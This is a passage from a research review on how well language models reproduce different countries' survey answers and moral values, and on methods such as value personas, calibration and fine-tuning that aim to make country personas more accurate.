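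The WVS result is more convincing than the result from the moral questionnaire. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, probably because the Chinese respondents disagreed more with one another. Every model leaned much further towards the Americans, but part of that lean would appear even in a model that gave the average Chinese answers. The WVS questions used here leave out politics, however, because the survey did not ask some political questions in China. Chinese models might differ more from American ones on the subjects that the Chinese government cares about most.

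Other comparisons also found that a model's country of origin matters little. Liu and colleagues found that when the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1 was closest to opinion in the United States and Chile, and matched similar countries to GPT-4. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, all ten models, including the Chinese models and the French one, leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

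Models built for one language predicted their home populations less accurately than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais on Arabic, YandexGPT on Russian and Airavata on Hindi. Jais's predictions for the three Arab countries were also worse than the answers it gave when no country was named. However, two of these models have only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is better evidence about small models than about models built for one language.

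### How a model redraws moral distances

Averages over countries can hide which differences a model loses. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, studied this by measuring how far apart each pair of countries is. They used 13 questions about whether actions are justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The distance between two countries is

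distance = √(Σ(a − b)² / n)

where a and b are the two countries' average answers to a question and n is the number of questions. They calculated the distances once from survey data and once from the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The prompts never named a country. The researchers asked each question in the languages used for the survey and combined the answers in proportion to how many people in each country had been interviewed in each language.

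The model understated the differences between Western countries and the rest of the world, but not the differences among countries within each group. Suppose, for example, that people in two Western countries rate divorce 8 and 7, and people in two non-Western countries rate it 3 and 2. If the model's answers are 8, 7, 7 and 6, the difference between the first and third countries falls from 5 to 1, while the difference within each pair stays at 1.

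The results varied by subject:

- *Personal morality* (homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex) produced most of the convergence. In every language, the model's answers stayed close to those of Western populations, who are more accepting of these things.
- *Dishonesty towards the state* (dodging taxes or fares, taking bribes and claiming benefits wrongly) met with near-total condemnation in every language. People are more lenient, and their leniency varies by country.
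- *Public order* (the death penalty, suicide and prostitution) divided people within both groups of countries, and the model found these more acceptable than people outside the West did.
- *Political violence* went the other way. People almost everywhere reject it, but the model found it moderately acceptable in many languages, so it exaggerated the differences between countries.

If the distance between two countries stays the same, it isn't necessarily correct, because random variation can also keep countries apart. The model's answers varied between languages in ways that did not follow language families. Twelve countries and territories from Mexico to Argentina were surveyed only in Spanish, so the method produces identical model answers for all of them.

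Naming the country in the prompt restores some of the variation between countries that models lose. *LLMs and Cultural Values* measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of countries' answers by their average. For the acceptability of homosexuality, the ratio was 0.59 for people. For models, it was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the nationality. For abortion, the ratios were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18. This measure somewhat overstates how much variation the models lose, because they gave high ratings for every country and a higher average lowers the ratio.

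On other questions, the models' answers varied between countries as much as people's did, or more. When asked how important leisure time is, people's answers varied by 0.14 and the models' by 0.22. Over all the WVS questions, the average variation was similar, at 0.21 for people and 0.18 for models. Flattening was therefore strongest on moral questions where societies disagree most. Sukiennik and colleagues found more general flattening when they scored models on Hofstede's six dimensions. The models' profiles of all 20 countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

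### The objection that the scores are unstable

All of these studies assume that a model has fairly stable answers to measure, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that it often does not. They put 180 survey questions to five models of the GPT-4o generation, reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply either with a number or with the full text of an option. These changes don't affect the meaning of a question, yet they often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so an effect of format could be mistaken for a difference between countries.

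Khan and colleagues also tested whether country prompts work. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. With a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers, it was 1.94 times that average. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a population than a model prompted to represent it.

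The first ratio is hard to believe. Given the figure of 0.114 for national differences, it implies that the models were wrong by about 0.7 on average, which would put them near the opposite end of the scale on most questions. The second is more plausible, but the answer format probably inflates it. A national average can fall halfway between two options on a four-point scale, and a model that has to choose one of them is then off by 0.17, even if its information about the country is accurate.

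Khan and colleagues also tested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between saving people from two countries, but when Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. This is a good reason not to call the original result a deep-seated bias. However, a neutral option can also hide a weak preference, so the test doesn't prove that the model has none.

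Khan and colleagues also grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and compared these groups with groups based on all six. The match was close to random for both people and models. Agreement with a country on a few values is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the rest, and presumably a worse one to agreement on interests.

Newer evidence suggests that the task matters more than the format. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The researchers compared each pair of settings for every model and question. In 37% of these 300 comparisons, the choices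 differed by more than chance would explain. The share was highest for Claude, at 55%.

They tested rewording and randomness on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, the setting mattered in 37% of comparisons, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the output in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. The effect of setting was also consistent across all five models, which favoured poorer countries more than usual in the video script and richer countries more than usual when they had no task. Survey studies nearly always use prompts with no task, so they may measure models at one end of their range.

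A statistically reliable change can still be small. The average gap between richer and poorer countries moved by about two places in a ranking of 15 on subjective questions, and by less than half a place on life expectancy and democracy. In a second experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving money to preventing nuclear war, and the rankings from different settings correlated at 0.96 on average. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was much less stable. For a typical pair, it was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another.

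### Which findings survive the objection

The models' general lean towards Western answers persists when the prompts change. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the examples in their prompts, then checked whether each model still matched the same countries best. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or more in almost every case, and at over 0.99 for GPT-5. This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' results, because individual answers can shift a lot without changing which countries a model resembles across 144 questions. Haslett and colleagues found the same lean across 20 models, two languages and two surveys.

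The evidence that prediction works better than playing a persona is fairly strong for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, since the advantage appeared in all 13 countries and seven languages. Prediction probably works better for Qwen too, but there is no sign that it does for Claude. However, Wedgwood and colleagues used only one phrasing of each instruction per language, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models or countries could easily disappear with another phrasing. The contrast between religion and trust in institutions is larger and recurred across models.

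Rankings of individual countries are much less secure, as are claims that one model represents a particular country best. Small benefits from using the local language are also doubtful, especially since the studies disagree about them. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results, but they don't conclude that such tests are worthless.

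It is less clear how well any survey result carries over to everyday use. Trhlik and colleagues asked for the models' own preferences and did not use country personas. A model given a Kenyan persona might answer survey questions accurately but express different values when it writes a Kenyan video script.

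## Attempts to make country personas more accurate

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to predict people's answers instead of role-playing them, which Wedgwood and colleagues found more accurate for most models. Other remedies put more information about people into the prompt, combine several personas for each country, or train the model on survey answers. Each remedy also tests an explanation of the errors. For example, if adding a description of Ghanaians' values to the prompt fixes a model's answers for Ghana, the model could already infer answers from values but was wrong about what Ghanaians value.

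### The people models invent

A country persona leaves the model to fill in the person's other details. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, write 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten traits such as religiosity, happiness and trust in others. The prompt let the model choose a plausible country, age and occupation for each persona.

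The model placed 17.5% of these personas in the United States, 8.7% in Poland and 6.1% in Mexico. It placed only 3.3% in India and 0.2% in China, though each has more than a sixth of the world's population. Most countries had less than 1%. Almost 99% of the personas were in their thirties or forties, and only 0.2% were outside the labour force.

The prompt didn't ask for a representative sample, and many of the trait combinations are rare in real life, which may have distorted the choice of countries. But none of the ten traits concerns age, so the narrow age range must come from the model. A researcher who used this model to invent a Japanese sample would probably get hardly any pensioners, although more than a quarter of Japanese people are 65 or older.

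### Personas written from measured values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, took the details from real people instead. Their method has four steps:

1. They drew respondents from a country's WVS sample and took their answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map that Tao and colleagues used.
2. A language model turned each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and each respondent's sentences became a persona.
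3. The model under test answered a different survey question as each persona, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to every option.
4. They averaged these probabilities over all the personas from the country.

The tests covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 35 questions and ten countries and territories. Nine of the ten, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, lie at the edges of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas came closer to people's average answer than a plain country persona or one based on traits such as age and education. The improvement was largest in places that training text probably covers poorly, such as Ghana. The models already did fairly well on the United Kingdom, so the gap in accuracy between countries narrowed.

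Adding nationality improved the demographic personas a lot but the value personas only a little. This suggests that models use a country's name mostly to infer its people's values, and that they often infer them incorrectly.

The test was easier than it seems, though, because several of the 35 questions closely resemble the ten used to build the personas. For example, a persona that includes how important God is to someone makes it easy to predict how important religion is to them, and one that includes signing petitions helps predict answers to questions about boycotts and demonstrations. Abels and colleagues also point out that researchers have written extensively about this cultural map, so models may have learned its associations unusually well.

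The wording of the sentences also affected accuracy. If a sentence said only that the person opposes homosexuality, the model might treat them as conservative about everything. Errors were smaller when the sentences discouraged such inferences. This fits Barrie and Cerina's finding that each synthetic respondent's opinions are too consistent with one another.

### Restoring variety

Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The usual fix is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On an ordered scale, this also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

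new share of an option ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here p is the model's original probability for the option, r is the option's number on the scale and T is the temperature. The researchers choose β so that the average answer stays the same, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. An invented example with five options and a temperature of 2 shows the effect:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
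| Model's original answers | 1% | 81% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 2.2 |
| Higher temperature only | 6% | 56% | 25% | 6% | 6% | 2.5 |
| With the correction | 11% | 65% | 19% | 3% | 2% | 2.2 |

The correction raises the standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.75 without changing the average. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The results came much closer to the human distributions, but the calibration only reproduces how much people disagree and adds no information about which people hold the unusual views.

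### When a better fit makes countries more alike

A method can reduce the error in every country and still lose the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the models' answers for each country were from the average across all countries, then divided the result by the same measure for human answers. They tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a personality test in three.

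| What the prompt described | Differences between countries, as a share of the human level |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile of personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

By one common distance measure, the detailed profiles gave the best fit in seven of eight comparisons, but they flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely because they drew the traits from the same list for every country, which gave Indian and Australian personas much the same mix of beliefs. Value personas avoid this problem because each country's personas come from its own respondents.

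The measure ignores the order of the answers, which partly explains why the very high figures for the plain country prompt seem to contradict the many studies in which models understate national differences. If a model has every Kenyan answer "very important" and every German "rather important", the two countries count as completely different, although their averages are only one step apart. A model that understates the variation within countries can therefore appear to exaggerate the differences between them. The percentages also overstate the size of the effect. When the researchers enlarged the real differences by half, the score rose to between 231% and 254%.

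### Several personas for each country

A single persona can overshoot, so Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, used a panel of four. They tested it on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. For each dilemma and country, the method works as follows:

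1. The model answers once without a persona and once as each of four people: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one who represents the whole country. The descriptions summarise WVS data and are in the local language.
2. A program records how strongly the model prefers one option each time and averages the four personas' preferences.
3. It searches twice for a small adjustment that none of the four would strongly oppose. The more the two searches disagree, the less of the adjustment it keeps.
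4. It blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

The researchers compared seven open models with people in 20 countries on six preferences, such as sparing the young or the larger group. The distance from people's preferences fell by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. The gains were uneven, as these results for Microsoft's Phi-4 show:

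| | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.497 | 0.243 |
| Japan | 0.395 | 0.195 |
| Ethiopia | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Brazil | 0.274 | 0.299 |
| Iran | 0.397 | 0.530 |
| Average of 20 countries | 0.454 | 0.346 |

Most of the gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average. Despite the paper's title, disagreement between the personas contributed almost nothing. When the researchers removed the adjustment in step 3, the average result improved slightly for all seven models.

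Much of the improvement may not depend on the country either. The researchers gave two Qwen2.5 models the profile of a random country or of the most distant one. This increased the distance by at most 0.003 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the reduction of about 0.09 from the whole method. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the increase was about 0.02.

The models' default answers may simply have been too extreme, in which case any method that moderated them would help everywhere. For four of the seven models, making the default answers less confident worked better than the full method. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used human data to choose how much to reduce confidence. They recommend that future tests include a version that doesn't use such data.

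### Training on survey answers

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained seven small open models using 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 WVS questions. They trained the models to give the most common answer in each of 50 groups, such as Buddhists, Malay women or men aged 25 to 34. They then tested the models on 48 groups left out of the training, such as Indian Hindus or Malays aged 55 to 64.

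Average accuracy on these new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without this training. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine traits, such as being Malay and being older, instead of memorising answers for each group.

The test can't establish this, because it tested models on new groups but not on new questions. All the groups had the same most common answer to 49 of the 214 questions, and they differed little on many others. A model could therefore improve a great deal just by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites earlier work on the same problem, in which models appeared to represent a whole population because they matched the majority.

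Training also had little effect on how the models discussed these subjects in their own words. When another model compared their written answers with GPT-4.1's, training raised their win rate on values by only 2.2 percentage points.

#### Who gained

Before training, the models were most accurate for younger, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. After training, the relative gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups narrowed from 24% to 18%, but the relative gap in the size of errors widened from 28% to about 34%. Tan and colleagues warn that training can worsen inequality even when every group has equal weight in the data.

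Whether the gap between groups widened depends on how it is calculated. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070 but grew as a share of the largest error. No group in this comparison was represented less accurately than before, but Malays aged 55 to 64, who were among the worst represented at the start, improved the least.

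#### New questions and lost variety

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) set a harder test by training models on 15 World Values Survey questions and evaluating them on six others, in 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, sex, religion, trust in others and position on the cultural map. Training raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, from 49.7% to 57.9%. A smaller Qwen model improved from 38.4% to 53.0%, only slightly more than the 52.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each question.

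Training made answers more accurate but less varied. Ziaei compared the spread of the model's answers within each country with the spread of people's answers, where a ratio of 1 means the two are equally varied. For Tulu, the ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. After training, it was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries but only 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

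A model inevitably loses some variety when it gives only its best guess for each person. Ziaei calculates that even the best possible guesses from these descriptions would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower than that, so the model's answers didn't reflect differences that the descriptions contained.

Most of the flattening had happened before the survey training. Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22 before any post-training, with no gap between Western and other countries. The gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which is also when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues saw the tilt towards Japan grow. After this stage, the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

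Raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed the trained model's answers. This is consistent with the success of Abels and colleagues' calibration, which adjusts the full set of probabilities and can use temperatures above 1. Ziaei had more success replacing a random 5% of the answers with those of a small model that had no survey training. This raised the overall ratio from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36.

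Another option is to train on the distribution of answers instead of individual answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained seven models this way. Their predictions improved for countries and questions left out of training, and for a separate Pew survey. But all seven still showed smaller differences between countries than the human data did.

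### Do the gains extend to interests and behaviour?

None of these remedies has been shown to make a model better at ranking what people in a country find interesting. Borah and colleagues' fine-tuning is the only attempt to improve such rankings directly, and its best result could be due to chance. Abels and colleagues' 35 questions include one about interest in politics and six about the importance of things such as family, leisure and work, but the study doesn't report results for these seven separately from those for questions on other subjects, such as trust in the courts.

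Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the four-person panel on a task other than surveys and dilemmas. They had models write short passages from prompts that didn't name a country, then used the panel to choose among five drafts. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the number of references to things typical of the intended country from 8 to 47 across 288 prompts. A plain average of the personas did just as well, with 49. When the prompt named the country, the panel reduced the number of such references. The panel can therefore steer writing toward a country the prompt doesn't name, but there is no sign that it works better than naming the country.

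Research in the opposite direction, from behaviour to survey answers, suggests that the link between the two is hard to use. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from real people's film reviews or shopping histories, then use them to predict the survey answers of American groups, such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49. On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance between predicted and real answers (lower is better) was 0.169 with film reviews and 0.163 with shopping histories. A prompt that gave only one trait, such as "You are Male", did better, at 0.151.

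One reason is that the model had to guess each reviewer's or shopper's age, politics and other traits, and often put them in the wrong group. Supplying the correct traits improved results substantially. Personas based on other answers from the same survey worked best. If film reviews reveal so little about opinions, opinions may also reveal little about which films people watch, but nobody appears to have tested whether personas based on values can predict this.

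### Data from the country itself

Most of these methods need a good survey of the population the model is supposed to represent. The latest WVS round covers about 66 countries and territories, but it leaves out some of the places that models have the least information about. On questions about the Middle East and North Africa, where half of the countries had no WVS data of their own, the four-person panel did worse than simply naming the country.

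Where a survey exists, the methods can still help with questions it didn't include. But they should then be compared with a regression on the same survey answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that regression predicted life satisfaction more accurately than language models did. Abels and colleagues compared their personas only with other prompts. For places without surveys, training on some countries to predict others, as in the study of whole distributions, is more promising.

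Matching national averages more closely also doesn't make a persona describe individuals well. The panel's young Iranian has the average values of young Iranians, so a model could match Iran's average while giving every young Iranian the same opinions. Dao-Sy and colleagues say that their personas are statistical summaries and that nobody should use the method to infer a person's values from their nationality. They would prefer that systems use a person's stated preferences where possible. Tan and colleagues warn that training on each group's most common answer can silence minorities within the group.

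Giving models more detail about each person can make personas more accurate. Park and colleagues (cited by Ziaei) gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with Americans. The models matched these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But this method requires interviewing every person, which is too expensive for most international surveys.
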